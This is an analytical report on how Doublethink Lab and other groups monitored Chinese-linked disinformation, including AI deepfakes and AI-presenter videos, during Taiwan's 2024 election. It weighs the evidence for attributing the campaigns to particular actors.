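# Doublethink Lab's monitoring of AI-generated disinformation in Taiwan's 2024 election

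## Doublethink Lab and how it watched the election

Taiwan elected a president and a legislature on 13 January 2024. Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which had governed for eight years, won the presidency with almost 5.6 million votes, or 40%. Hou Yu-ih of the Kuomintang (KMT), the party more open to closer ties with China, took 33.5%, and Ko Wen-je of the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) took 26.5%. The DPP became the first party to win three presidential elections in a row since direct elections began in 1996, but Lai's share was well below the 57% that Tsai Ing-wen, the outgoing DPP president, won in 2020. In the legislature, the DPP fell from 61 seats to 51, six short of a majority. The KMT rose to 52, and the TPP won eight, enough to decide votes between the two larger parties.

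The Chinese government claims Taiwan as its territory and has long tried, partly by covert means, to turn Taiwanese opinion towards unification. Doublethink Lab, a non-profit organisation in Taipei, studies these covert efforts. It belongs to a wave of monitoring groups that Ferenczy and Lau, in *From Taipei to Brussels* (2025), trace to two shocks in 2018. One was the local elections, which many Taiwanese suspected China of influencing. The other was the suicide of a Taiwanese diplomat in Japan, after a false story from China that the Chinese embassy had rescued Chinese tourists from a typhoon while he left Taiwanese tourists stranded. An early Doublethink Lab web page gives its founding date as September 2019 and lists Puma Shen, a criminologist at National Taipei University, as chairman and Wu Ming-hsuan, an activist and web engineer, as chief executive.

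The lab's first large study covered the 2020 presidential election. *Dissecting China's Information War*, an article by Liu and Ma for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, reported Shen's summary of the study. Shen said that Chinese operations were decentralised and often incoherent, because the Communist Party has many units for such work and also hires private companies. Analysts therefore could not expect one recognisable style.

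The lab's main category is foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), meaning deceptive, coordinated efforts by a foreign actor to shape another country's public debate. The European Union's diplomatic service developed the concept. Niven, writing as a member of the lab in *Stronger Together* (2024), points out that the EU definition covers behaviour, not content. A true story can therefore be part of FIMI if a foreign government's agents spread it under false identities, while a false story that a Taiwanese voter repeats in good faith is not. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a narrower term for accounts that hide who runs them and act together to make a message look popular. Spamouflage, which some researchers call Dragonbridge and Microsoft calls Storm-1376, is a large network of fake accounts linked to the Chinese state. It is the Communist Party's largest, according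 to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Attribution means judging who made or ran an operation, and how sure the evidence allows one to be.

Two kinds of synthetic media come up repeatedly in accounts of this election. A deepfake is audio or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. An AI presenter is a synthetic on-screen host that reads a script in a synthetic voice and need not imitate a real person. AI presenters narrated many of the videos about "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen" (the e-book), a document of false and unproven claims about the president.

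### The Monitoring Hub's method

Since 2020 the lab has monitored FIMI in Taiwan through the Monitoring Hub, a joint project with fact-checkers, researchers and other civil society groups. The lab published its full account of the 2024 election, *Artificial Multiverse*, that August. This report takes the lab's findings from the shorter brief by Ferenczy and Lau. Lau works at the lab.

From 1 October 2023 to 31 January 2024, the Hub's analysts monitored social media every day. Ferenczy and Lau list Facebook, Instagram, the Taiwanese forums PTT and Dcard, and the Chinese platforms Weibo and Xiaohongshu. Monitoring both sides of the Taiwan Strait matters because a story can travel in either direction. The list is not exhaustive. It omits YouTube and TikTok, where most of the e-book videos circulated and where the lab also recorded bot activity.

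All of this work used open sources, so the analysts saw roughly what an attentive user could see. Only the platforms hold data such as the IP addresses people log in from, and Niven explains that outside researchers have traditionally depended on the platforms for attribution. The lab's one way around this was a coalition of fact-checkers, cybersecurity experts, academics and FIMI investigators that could report suspected violations directly to Meta, Facebook's owner. The lab organised the coalition six months before the vote, as it had for the 2022 local elections. The coalition's reports led to the removal of a network of fake accounts in Cambodia that had attacked politicians in the run-up to the election.

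The Hub looked for four signs:

- false information about the election or current events
- narratives in line with Beijing's information warfare against Taiwan
- data pointing to suspected Chinese actors among those spreading a story
- coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Falsehood is the easiest of these to establish but the least informative about origin. Refuting a rumour does not show who started it, and Taiwanese pundits and voters can invent rumours on their own. The test also misses conspiracy theories, which nobody can verify, and true information taken out of context. Niven observes that authoritarian governments are moving towards both.

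When a message matches Beijing's narratives, an analyst learns who stands to gain from it. But the match is a weak clue to foreign involvement, because one of Taiwan's main parties shares some of those narratives. *Election Interference and Information Manipulation* (2024) came out of a roundtable that the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, held in Washington with the lab and other Taiwanese groups. It says that China's campaign portrayed the DPP as a party that would bring on a confrontation, and that KMT candidates adopted the same view. The views of a KMT voter who sincerely fears war under the DPP would therefore match Beijing's narratives without any foreign involvement. Narratives can also match because Beijing copied them from Taiwan. Niven writes that China now relies less on launching attacks through its own assets abroad and more on amplifying stories that Taiwanese influencers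 have seeded.

Data about who spreads a story come closest to showing who is behind it. When a Chinese state newspaper prints a rumour, its role is public. With anonymous accounts, analysts have to work from traces such as simplified Chinese characters, which people in mainland China use, while Taiwanese write traditional ones. A post in simplified characters from a supposed Taiwanese is suspicious, but it does not show who employs the writer, and Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia use the same script. Proof that an account spread a rumour also does not show that its owner started it.

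Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is good evidence of deception, since ordinary people rarely post the same text from multiple fake accounts. It is harder to tell who commissioned it. Niven describes an industry of public relations agencies, private firms and crime syndicates that sells this service to companies and politicians as well as to states. He adds that generative AI is making the behaviour harder to spot, because bots that once all posted the same sentence can now each word the message differently.

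After gathering material with these signs, the Hub asked whether someone abroad had started or coordinated the activity, and whether those involved had ties to Chinese entities. As the Cambodian network illustrates, these are separate questions, because an operator can be outside Taiwan without working for Beijing. Ferenczy and Lau don't say how many signs a story had to carry or how much proof the second step required. They usually refer to "suspected PRC-aligned actors" (PRC being the People's Republic of China), which describes whose side the accounts appeared to take and doesn't claim that a Chinese agency gave the order.

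The Hub then sorted the narratives into five themes: weak governance, defence and conflict in the Taiwan Strait, cross-Strait and diplomatic relations, controversies about parties and politicians, and problems with democratic procedures. The e-book would fall under politicians. Rumours of ballot-stuffing and disappearing ink, which circulated before and after the vote according to GMF, would fall under procedures. Ferenczy and Lau think the narratives as a whole aimed to discredit the DPP and foster hostility towards it. This is partly a result of the Hub's search method, because it looked for narratives in line with Beijing's, and Beijing opposes the DPP. The collection doesn't measure how much falsehood was aimed at the other parties.

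"Weak governance" is the hardest theme to monitor, because any opposition accuses the government of it. At a press conference on 19 January 2024, six days after the vote, the lab's analysts conceded that they had difficulty separating manipulation from genuine public opinion. Taiwan News noted that this left the extent of China's influence unclear.

### The rumours about Indian workers

One of the lab's two main case studies did not depend on AI. In late September 2023 the press reported that Taiwan and India might sign an agreement to bring in up to 100,000 Indian workers to relieve a labour shortage. On Taiwanese forums and in some media, this became a claim that 100,000 would arrive all at once, and posters added racist warnings that Taiwan would turn into an island of sexual assault. GMF places the campaign after the two governments had signed a memorandum. Ferenczy and Lau's wording,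 "potential agreement", fits the timing better, because Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, still described the talks as under way in a post of 12 November.

Chinese actors joined in after the story had already begun to spread. The *Fujian Daily*, a newspaper on the mainland coast facing Taiwan, reproduced posts by Taiwanese users under headlines about dissatisfaction on the island. On X, fake accounts replied to Radio Free Asia's post, opposing the workers and recommending economic cooperation with China. Many of these accounts posed as Taiwanese users but wrote in simplified characters. In early December, a small protest against the plan took place in Taipei.

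All four signs are present here. The claim of a single mass arrival was false, the hostility served Beijing's interest in keeping Taiwan and India apart, a Chinese newspaper took part openly, and fake accounts pushed the same message. The evidence suggests that Chinese actors amplified a quarrel that had started in Taiwan, but it does not show that they organised the protest. Ferenczy and Lau stress that it is difficult to attribute either the online or the offline activity to Chinese actors.

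Niven had made a stronger claim a year earlier. He says the coalition uncovered a covert campaign in which "malign actors" tried to start an astroturf protest, one that imitates a grassroots movement. He also says that the coalition caught the campaign before it spread beyond its echo chambers, and that a media partner warned the Indian public in advance. But the protest still took place, and elsewhere in the same report Niven counts a move from online to offline as a form of impact that early detection should prevent. The warnings may have helped keep the protest small, but neither account offers evidence of this. On who was behind the campaign, the more cautious account is safer because it claims no more than the newspaper pages and fake replies support.

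### Party ties and foreign money

Because the method leaves so much to judgement, it matters who applies it. On 15 November 2023, six weeks into the monitoring, the Democratic Progressive Party approved its list of candidates for the seats that Taiwan fills by party vote, and placed Puma Shen second. Lai presented the top three names as professionals chosen on a "cross-party" principle. In *DPP unveils legislator-at-large list, with Kuma Academy’s Puma Shen*, Chen and Pan described Shen as the lab's chairman and the first twelve places as safe. Shen told them that he would set up defence networks against "cognitive warfare", the usual Taiwanese term for Chinese influence operations. He entered the legislature, and in May 2026 the DPP nominated him for mayor of Taipei in that November's local elections. The Taipei Times called him a former director of the lab when it reported the nomination.

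The lab issued a statement on Shen's candidacy on 16 November, the day after his nomination. A volunteer who signs as E on Cofacts, a crowd-sourced fact-checking site, cites the statement as evidence that Shen gave up the chair before he became a legislator. In a second reply, E says that Shen resigned from his posts at civil society groups after the nomination because of the conflict of interest. E does not give the date of the resignation in either reply. Shen was thus chairman for at least the first six weeks of the four-month monitoring period, and a candidate of the governing party for the rest of the campaign. On 28 November the Democratic Progressive Party had him speak at a press event about Chinese election interference, which his old organisation was then monitoring.

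Critics focused more on the lab's funding than on the party list. In early 2025, as the Trump administration targeted the US Agency for International Development (USAID), a viral post that a reader submitted to Cofacts alleged that the lab had received US$1.35 million, backed by USAID money, from George Soros's philanthropy, the Open Society Foundations. The post's writer asked whether a group that publishes reports on Chinese influence while relying on foreign grants had become a hired hand of foreign capital. The figure comes from a hostile source and remains an allegation.

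E, answering a video with similar charges, did not deny the Open Society grants but argued that Taiwanese law lets associations accept foreign donations, that a private foundation may support whom it likes, and that anyone can look up the grants. E flatly denied any USAID funding, saying that a search of US federal spending records had found no payment to the lab and that the agency's one payment to Open Society had financed a study of economic recovery after the pandemic. Open Society money was common in this field. In a reply to another viral post on Cofacts, E put the foundation's grants to the Taiwan FactCheck Center at about US$460,000 between 2021 and 2024. The lab also has European backing, since Niven mentions EU funding for a shared database of FIMI incidents in the Indo-Pacific.

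TVBS News' *Puma Shen defends AIT funding amid controversy* (2025) covers a separate dispute in March 2025. Shen acknowledged money from the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, and said that scholars normally take international grants. The sponsorship discussed in the dispute went to the Kuma Academy, a civil defence group Shen co-founded, so it is poor evidence about the lab.

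These replies address legality and USAID but not the stronger objection, which is that a group whose chairman was running for the governing party was deciding which criticisms of the government to classify as foreign manipulation. Shen's resignation reduced that conflict of interest but didn't remove it, because his colleagues and their categories stayed the same. E's defence of the lab also repeats the method's weakest inference. E suggested that Beijing might be behind the attacks because one of the critics, the commentator Tsai Cheng-yuan, was the Taiwanese political figure quoted most by Chinese state media and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok). But Tsai could be quoted by Chinese media and still hold his opinions sincerely. *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, by IORG, another Taiwanese research group in the field, advises against such unsubstantiated accusations.

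In the lab's favour, the writer of the viral post did not dispute any particular finding, and some of the evidence does not depend on trusting the lab. Anyone could read the *Fujian Daily* articles, and Meta had its own data on the Cambodian accounts. The lab also published results unfavourable to the DPP. According to Taiwan News, one finding the lab presented six days after the election was that the ruling party "is seen as a significant generator of fake news".

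## Fake voices and altered videos, August 2023 to election day

Ferenczy and Lau mention deepfakes in general terms when reporting Doublethink Lab's findings, but they include none of the individual fakes described below. The only AI case they examine is the e-book. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that the lab also found that generative AI let operators produce written posts with fewer people and vary their timing as well as their wording. The evidence on fake voices and altered videos comes mostly from Microsoft, the Taiwan FactCheck Center (a non-profit that investigates circulating claims) and the Investigation Bureau (an agency of Taiwan's justice ministry).

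In May 2023, Taiwan's legislature made spreading a deepfake of a candidate punishable by up to seven years in prison, as the Center explained in *2024 Election Fact-Checking Notes* (2023).

### August to November

In the first known case, several Taiwanese media outlets received an e-mail on the evening of 16 August 2023 with a 58-second recording, supposedly of Ko Wen-je at an internal TPP meeting. Lai, then vice president, was on a trip to Paraguay and the United States at the time. A voice like Ko's said in broken sentences that Lai had gone to the US for an "interview" and that people could collect NT$800 (about US$25) each for turning out to support him. The TPP denied that Ko had said this and reported the file to the Investigation Bureau.

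A fact-checking group consulted experts but could not settle whether the recording was forged, Hung, Fu and colleagues report in *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*. On 25 August the Bureau announced that detection software had rated it very likely a deepfake. The software came from the US, 404 Media reported in *Taiwan Claims Deepfake Audio Is Defaming a Presidential Candidate*. The Bureau did not identify a genuine recording that had been altered, so the case for forgery rests on the software's rating and the party's denial. Chiu Yi, a former KMT legislator, later described a second suspicious recording, about a joint KMT-TPP ticket, but it had already disappeared from the internet.

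The next fake altered real footage of Lai. On November 16, while the KMT and the TPP were negotiating a joint ticket, several broadcasters streamed his comments on the talks. He said that the two parties did not represent mainstream opinion and that their candidates would not make a good combination. An obscure YouTube account then posted a 27-second version in which he appeared to say the opposite.

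The FactCheck Center found the original video with a keyword search and compared it with the altered one. The forger had cut out the word "not". The picture jumped at 11, 17 and 22 seconds, and Lai's lips often did not match the words. The outdoor background noise was missing, and there was a regular knocking sound that did not belong there. Hsu Chih-chung, who develops detection tools at National Cheng Kung University, thought the forger had edited the pictures conventionally, without swapping a face. Two other academics, Liao Yuan-fu and Wang Hsin-min, judged the voice synthetic, though Liao said complete certainty would require a spectral analysis. Wang said the mixture works because most of the footage is genuine, so the mouth looks more natural than in a wholly synthetic video and the forger needs less skill.

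Hung and colleagues write that the video spread rapidly, but the Center says that law enforcement spotted it quickly and the platform removed it before it spread widely. The Center's account is probably more reliable because the Center investigated at the time, while Hung and colleagues worked from secondary material.

### December

One deepfake of the campaign seems to have started as a joke. In December a TikTok video showed Xi Jinping, China's leader, telling the Taiwanese to cherish their right to vote and not to mess it up. In *Seeing is not believing*, an analysis for the Center, Li (2023) traced the pictures to 2018 news footage of Xi talking about talent and innovation. A thin line on his forehead showed where somebody had altered the face. An account that regularly mocked Xi was among the first to post the video and had labelled it as an insult to him. Other users then added captions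 presenting it as Chinese goodwill towards KMT and TPP candidates.

Li's article appeared on 25 December, less than three weeks before the vote, and its main finding was that AI still played a small part. Most of the false pictures and recordings about the election were "cheap fakes", made by conventional editing or by describing genuine material falsely. Deepfakes mostly made politicians appear to say things they hadn't said, while cheap fakes were often about the voting process. One was a video alleging a rigged count, which had circulated in previous elections and returned with a slightly different claim. Li gives no totals, and the finding describes what the Center's fact-checkers were seeing, so it can't be used to work out a share of what voters saw.

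AI videos became more common in the last month before the vote. On 18 December a YouTube account with 25 subscribers posted spliced news footage with an audio track in which Lai seemed to attack his own party. The voice complained of mask and test shortages during the pandemic, suggested corruption over vaccines, and called himself "immoral Lai", a pun on his given name. The Center found no public remarks or press reports that matched the audio, and a forensic platform classified the file as tampered with. Hsu ran his own comparison and concluded that the voice was synthetic, but so close to Lai's that most people would struggle to tell. He thought the content was a better clue than the sound, since a candidate was unlikely to insult himself and his party.

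In another video, a female AI presenter alleged that Lai had three mistresses, repeating unsubstantiated rumours from a decade earlier. Her unnatural eye and lip movements and flaws in the background suggested that she was synthetic. The accounts that spread the video provided more useful evidence. *A New Trick in Election Rumours*, by the Center's reporter Chen Hsi-an, identified 101 accounts that had publicly uploaded, shared or commented on it on Facebook. Of these, 98 had published their first public content between 16 September and 1 December 2022. Ninety-four of the 101 showed only a profile picture, and five had posts with photos, text and hashtags copied from other people's Instagram accounts.

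The accounts joined within the same eleven weeks, stayed almost silent for a year and then all promoted one video. Ordinary users don't behave this way, so the pattern is strong evidence of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, though the owner could be a state agency or a dealer who sells fake accounts to anyone. The Center also saw such accounts post the same rumour in Facebook groups of opposing political camps and suspected an attempt to polarise them, but a hired spammer who only wanted reach might do the same.

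Li (2024) reports in *Seeing is not believing (part II)* how the Investigation Bureau described the spread of the AI videos of these weeks. Uploaders first put them on YouTube, Facebook and other platforms. Several Facebook pages, some of them run from Cambodia and Myanmar, then boosted them. The videos then reached Taiwanese Facebook groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs, where members would not expect a political campaign. Li does not say whether these pages belonged to the Cambodian network removed after the lab's coalition reported it.

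Investigators found a more direct sign of a link to China in a video of 22 December, in which a YouTube account called TrueTJL alleged that Lai had once been an informant for the Investigation Bureau. Three days later the Bureau declared the video AI-generated or deepfaked and said it had traced an IP address to mainland China, according to a press report quoted on Cofacts. The Bureau said only that it did not rule out foreign forces. That caution was right, because people can route their internet connections through other countries. The Bureau was also not a disinterested source, since the allegation concerned its own past.

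The Center's work on the same video, which does not rely on the Bureau, supports the suspicion of an organised campaign. Chen lists eight YouTube channels that uploaded the video on 25 December. Three were created that day. Two were old channels that had published one video or none, and two more had posted material unrelated to Taiwanese politics years earlier and seemed to belong to foreigners. Chen infers that the operators created some channels and bought others.

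Such videos were easy to make. The Center's reporters fed part of their own article into an AI tool and had a smooth video in two minutes. A more polished one, with a coherent story, a voice-over, subtitles and an AI presenter, took less than half an hour and required no technical skill.

On 29 December Facebook users began to share a 20-second clip of Rob Wittman, vice chairman of the US House Armed Services Committee. He appeared to endorse Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim, and to promise faster arms sales if they won. The clip probably came from a personal TikTok account, and it also spread on Reddit and PTT. In a fact-check dated 30 December 2023, the Center matched it to an interview that WUSA9, a Washington television station, had broadcast on 2 March 2022. Wittman's tie, his badge with the American and Ukrainian flags and a man in grey behind him were the same in both. The interview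 was about Ukraine, the US economy and Covid. The forger had joined two passages of it and changed Wittman's voice and lips. DisinfoWatch, a Canadian monitoring project, reports that the news agency AFP traced the clip to the same interview.

Li points out that most Taiwanese know little about American politics, so they had a harder time spotting this fake than one of Lai. DisinfoWatch thinks the clip was meant to make voters fear US meddling. It infers this from the clip's content, but a DPP supporter hoping to win votes could have made the same clip.

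### January and election day

The research group Taiwan AI Labs detected "a significant number" of possibly AI-generated scandal videos in the week to 6 January, and said that troll groups were helping to spread them. Its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) describes the videos only as "potentially" AI-generated. Hung and colleagues use the AI label more loosely. They apply it to a rumour from the last week of the campaign that Lai had an illegitimate child, but the evidence they describe is a supposed DNA report, which could have been forged without AI, posted on a hacker forum and on X by two accounts with one post each. They also list sex videos said to show two politicians, though they concede that outsiders could hardly tell whether these were authentic.

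On 9 January, a week after Lai released the campaign film *On the Road*, accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok published an altered version at the same time. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, describes the case, drawing on a study by the political scientist Austin Wang.

The last known fake of the campaign grew out of an older method, the forged letter. Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, had run for president as an independent and withdrawn in November without endorsing anyone. Wu, Lin and Chung reported in *Gou's office says it could take legal action over letter* that an open letter in his name, circulated online on 11 January, backed the KMT's Hou. Gou's office denied issuing it. The Center noted that Hsuan Ming-chih, a Taiwanese businessman and old friend of Gou's, told reporters the same day that the letter had come through him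 and that he had put Gou's thoughts into words.

On election day, audio clips of Gou's voice endorsing the same candidate appeared on YouTube. In *Same targets, new playbooks*, Microsoft attributes them to Spamouflage and says YouTube acted before they reached many people. Microsoft also found that the network promoted AI-generated memes of Lai in December, with a countdown of the days left to remove the DPP from power. If both Hsuan and Microsoft are right, a network linked to the Chinese state picked up a forgery that a Taiwanese businessman had started circulating. That would be the same order of events as in the rumours about Indian workers.

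Microsoft calls the audio "suspected" and "likely" AI-generated on the grounds that Gou never made such a statement. This shows that the endorsement was false, but not that AI generated the voice, since an impersonator could have recorded it.

### How investigators identified the fakes

Finding the original footage gives the strongest proof, because anyone can then compare the two versions. This settled the cases of Wittman, Xi and Lai's comments on the alliance. Chen Pei-huang (2024) writes in *Facing the Challenge of AI Disinformation* that when the Center checked the alliance video, an AI detection tool was inconclusive, but a reverse image search on screenshots led to the real interview. The method only works if the forger reused public material, so it can't be used on a cloned voice reading a new script.

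Investigators used context and software to assess such recordings. For context, they checked who posted the file, whether the speaker would plausibly say such things and whether any journalist had reported them. These checks worked well against the audio of Lai insulting himself, but a fake with a more believable statement would be harder to catch.

Voice-comparison software measures how closely a recording resembles genuine samples of the speaker. Hsu's system gives a score between 0 and 1, and genuine recordings usually score above 0.75. The Center reported that he used it on a later fake of Lai, which scored 0.52. He cautioned that noise, as well as synthesis, could have lowered the score. Scoring a fake as genuine is a more serious error, since voice cloning is meant to produce a match.

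In one recording, Lai seemed to criticise Tsai. Lee Chih-te, the head of Asia Fact Check Lab, told the workshop that Chen covered in July 2024 that a detection platform had found no obvious edits and a close match to Lai's voice. His team rejected the recording because they traced it to a Chinese social media account that had posted falsehoods before, and because the speaker never paused for breath. The recording probably appeared after the election, because the Center dates what appears to be the same one to 20 May 2024, the day Lai took office. The Center's software rated that recording as very likely tampered with, so the two tools may have given conflicting results for the same file.

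Taiwan's police had the same problem before the election. A video that circulated in 2023 showed a man who resembled Vice Premier Cheng Wen-tsan entering a hotel room with a woman. Cheng said he was not the man. The Criminal Investigation Bureau tested the video with two foreign programs, which reportedly cost NT$20 million (about US$637,000) including equipment. Deepware found no signs of a deepfake, which the police attributed to the video's poor resolution, while Sensity gave a 65% probability that it was one. Because the results disagreed, the police declared the test inconclusive. Hsu told the workshop that some forgers lower the picture quality on purpose to defeat detection. Weber Lai, a broadcasting professor who discussed the test in the Taipei Times, feared that a similar video could appear the day before the vote.

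## The "Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen" and the question of who was behind it

The e-book appeared online in December 2023 under the pseudonym Lin Leshu. It mixed facts with political rumours, accused Tsai of corruption and claimed she had gained power through sex. Ferenczy and Lau think the operators wanted to hurt the DPP by damaging her reputation, although Lai, the party's candidate, would have been the more obvious target.

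Somebody uploaded the file to Zenodo, an open repository where researchers share papers and data. The fullest investigation outside Taiwan is ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), published five days after the vote. According to ASPI, the operators sent the link to prominent Chinese-language commentators. Ferenczy and Lau add that influencers and private individuals received messages about the e-book. On 2 January fake accounts began posting about it in bulk on X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok, and on 4 January the videos began appearing on YouTube.

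In the videos, AI presenters read out parts of the text. Hundreds of accounts were posting them, and some of the presenters resembled newscasters, foreigners and Santa Claus, according to a Taipei Times story reproduced in part in Newsweek Japan's *China is posting fake videos of president* (2024). The operators also made versions in Chinese languages other than Mandarin, such as Cantonese. Li reports that fake accounts shared the videos first and that other fake accounts left identical comments underneath. The videos also reached a website devoted mainly to literature.

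On the morning of 9 January, Austin Wang publicly exposed many of the accounts. Taiwan AI Labs then checked the YouTube channels for its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report*. Most of the channels had been created between 5 and 8 January and had uploaded only videos related to the e-book. YouTube suspended all the channels that ASPI had found.

### Why anyone would circulate a 300-page book

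The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN)'s *Lessons from Taiwan’s Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* (2024) reports that researchers concluded the e-book was a script for AI videos. The book had puzzled them at first because it seemed a poor way to reach voters. "Nobody's reading a spammy book that someone spammed into their email," Doublethink Lab's Tim Niven told *Foreign Policy*, in a remark quoted by GIJN.

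This explanation fits how the operators used the text. Reading the whole book aloud would take roughly six or seven hours, but the presenters read only short sections, so one text could supply many videos. The operators could change the face, the voice or the language without writing anything new. The book also gave the presenters a source to cite, so when they accused the president of promiscuity, they appeared to be newsreaders covering a story rather than unknown people passing on gossip.

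It is less certain that the operators planned this from the start. They may have hoped that commentators would take up the book, then turned to videos when too few did. The order of events fits either account. Jerry Yu, a senior analyst at the lab, saw the timing as deliberate. According to Taiwan News, he said at the lab's press conference after the election that Chinese operators had waited until December for conflict to emerge before releasing false stories about Tsai's "secret history".

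GMF describes the e-book as AI-generated. This is probably a mistake, since Ferenczy and Lau, ASPI and Li all mention AI only in connection with the videos.

The published figures for the operation measure different things:

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 318 pages | ASPI | Length of the document |
| About 100,000 words | Ferenczy and Lau | Length of the text, probably in Chinese characters |
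| Over 27,000 | Ferenczy and Lau | Downloads of the e-book |
| Over 20 | Ferenczy and Lau | Versions of the AI videos, mainly on YouTube and TikTok |
| At least 490 | ASPI | YouTube videos that referred to the e-book, 4 to 10 January |

The last two figures are compatible, because many channels can upload the same version. If all 490 uploads were copies of the versions the lab counted, each version would average about two dozen uploads. But ASPI included any video that referred to the document, and nobody has published a comparison of the two sets. The download figure is also hard to interpret, because journalists and researchers downloaded the file to study it, and the operators could have inflated the count with software. None of these numbers measures how many Taiwanese voters saw the material.

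### Language and software

The lab's main evidence of Chinese involvement is that the e-book has errors throughout from the conversion of simplified characters into traditional ones. These errors occur because one simplified character can stand for several traditional ones. The simplified character 发, for example, replaces both 發 ("to send out") and 髮 ("hair"), so careless conversion can produce 髮 where the writer meant 發. A Taiwanese author who typed in traditional characters would not make this kind of mistake.

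The security official behind the Taipei Times story also said the videos contained phrases not routinely used in Taiwan. Both observations make a Taiwanese author unlikely and suggest the writer was used to mainland Chinese. They also suggest an attempt to reach Taiwanese readers, since there was otherwise no need to convert the text. But they don't show who employed the writer.

ASPI also found evidence in the file's metadata, the hidden information a program stores about a document. Somebody had removed most of it, but the rest showed that the author had used the word processor in WPS, an office package from the Chinese company Kingsoft. ASPI says this program is commonly used only in mainland China. This is further evidence of a Chinese-language toolset. Someone could have planted it to frame China, though nothing suggests that anyone did.

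The video software is weaker evidence. The makers edited some videos in CapCut, which belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. But people all over the world use CapCut, so using it is almost no evidence of where an editor lives. The identification of CapCut also has fewer independent sources than it seems to. ASPI credits it to a Taipei Times story, which Microsoft also cites when it describes AI presenters made with CapCut in campaigns about Taiwanese officials.

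ASPI identified two other tools itself. At least one video seemed to use a "speaking portrait", a photorealistic presenter from the US-based company D-ID. Only paying subscribers could use that presenter, so D-ID should have had a payment record, which might identify the maker better than anything visible in the video. ASPI does not report one, and it stresses that it is not accusing D-ID of knowingly helping.

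Another video appeared to come from Weta365, an app by the Chinese AI company Mobvoi, whose investors have included Google and Volkswagen. ASPI found a case study on the app's website of Chinese police officers using it for training videos, and concluded that Mobvoi might cooperate more deeply with China's security or intelligence services. The case study isn't enough to support this conclusion, because it shows only that Chinese police were customers, and a company can sell the same app to the police and to a private propagandist.

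### The link to Spamouflage

ASPI judged that the network promoting the e-book was "likely" linked to Spamouflage. ASPI has good evidence that Spamouflage was active in the election, but most of it concerns material other than the e-book. Accounts on X, Facebook, Medium and Taiwanese blog sites claimed that Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim, had secretly agreed to buy NT$2 trillion (US$65 billion) of American arms, and called the pair "America's pets". The network stepped up its attacks on the DPP after the joint KMT-TPP ticket collapsed in November. It also harassed other DPP politicians, accusing the foreign minister, Joseph Wu, of affairs and sexual harassment, and posting sexist abuse in reply to the legislator Lin Ching-yi.

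The strongest clue was the history of the accounts attacking Lai and Hsiao. They had taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns against the Chinese virologist Yan Limeng, the businessman Guo Wengui and Chinese dissidents, and had spread false claims about Japan's release of treated wastewater. A Taiwanese party trying to beat Lai would have had no reason to do most of this, so the history suggests a known network that targets Beijing's opponents.

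ASPI also noted that these accounts tended to post between 9am and 9pm, which it called Beijing business hours. But Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia share Beijing's time zone, so the hours don't distinguish a mainland operator from a Taiwanese one. They also cover most of an ordinary person's waking day. MERICS's *In a savvy disinformation offensive, China takes aim at Taiwan election* describes a more telling pattern that Meta researchers had found in earlier Chinese networks. Clusters of accounts posted in bursts in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, with breaks for lunch and supper. That suggests people working shifts in an office, though it doesn't identify their employer.

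Neither the account histories nor the posting hours come from the e-book videos. Most of the YouTube channels were only a few days old, so ASPI could hardly have identified them from past campaigns. ASPI's specific evidence linking the e-book to Spamouflage is that it was uploaded to Zenodo, where Spamouflage-linked operators had previously uploaded a document claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States. The repetition is suggestive because a research repository is an odd place for a political smear, but anyone can upload to Zenodo, including imitators. ASPI may have had other reasons for calling the accounts that pushed the e-book "Spamouflage-linked", but its article does not give them.

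Microsoft's findings give some support for a link to Spamouflage, which it calls Storm-1376. It says the network had used AI news presenters since at least February 2023. One presenter appeared both in a Storm-1376 campaign aimed at Taiwan and in the network's videos blaming the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar. This would be strong evidence of common control if the operators had designed the presenter for themselves, but other customers could have used the same face if it was a stock figure from CapCut. AI voices and presenters are also not unique to Spamouflage, since ASPI had found a separate YouTube network of Chinese origin in late 2023 that relied on them.

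Microsoft also claims less than some accounts of its findings suggest. It says that Storm-1376 amplified several of the AI items that circulated before the election and created content in at least two campaigns, but it doesn't say in its text that the e-book was one of them. *Chinese cyber threats target PH, ASEAN nations amid Western military exercises* (2024), an article on the Philippine news site Rappler about Microsoft's findings, presents the distribution of the e-book as a Storm-1376 campaign.

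ASPI published clearer evidence about a different operation in the same election. On 17 December an anonymous user of BreachForums, a hacking forum, posted what purported to be leaked Taiwanese government documents. On 7 January another user posted the fake DNA test about Lai's supposed illegitimate child. Fake accounts that had shared links to the documents then mentioned the child nearly 20,000 times, including more than 13,000 times on the eve of the vote. Almost all the accounts on X had retweeted one account that Meta had already linked to a network based in China. The accounts also posed as Indian citizens and criticised India's government, mainly over the north-eastern state of Manipur. Outsiders can check retweets and old posts, but ASPI said only that the accounts were "likely" linked to the network Meta had found, and it treated them as a separate actor from Spamouflage.

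Even with this thinner evidence, Spamouflage is the most probable promoter of the e-book. The operation resembles the network's earlier work in its use of Zenodo, mass posting and AI presenters, and ASPI and Microsoft both found the network attacking the DPP in the same weeks. This does not establish that Spamouflage also wrote the book, because the network could have promoted somebody else's text, as it seems to have done with the forged endorsement by Terry Gou. The language errors suggest a mainland writer, but Ferenczy and Lau say the author remains unidentified.

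### From the network to the Chinese state

If Spamouflage ran the campaign, there is good reason to suspect the Chinese state. ASPI says the network has links to Chinese law enforcement and coordinates with the foreign ministry and the United Front Work Department, a Communist Party body that cultivates allies outside the party. ASPI bases the claim of coordination on internal communications that the US Department of Justice made public. These documents concern the network as a whole, however, and do not show that an official ordered the e-book.

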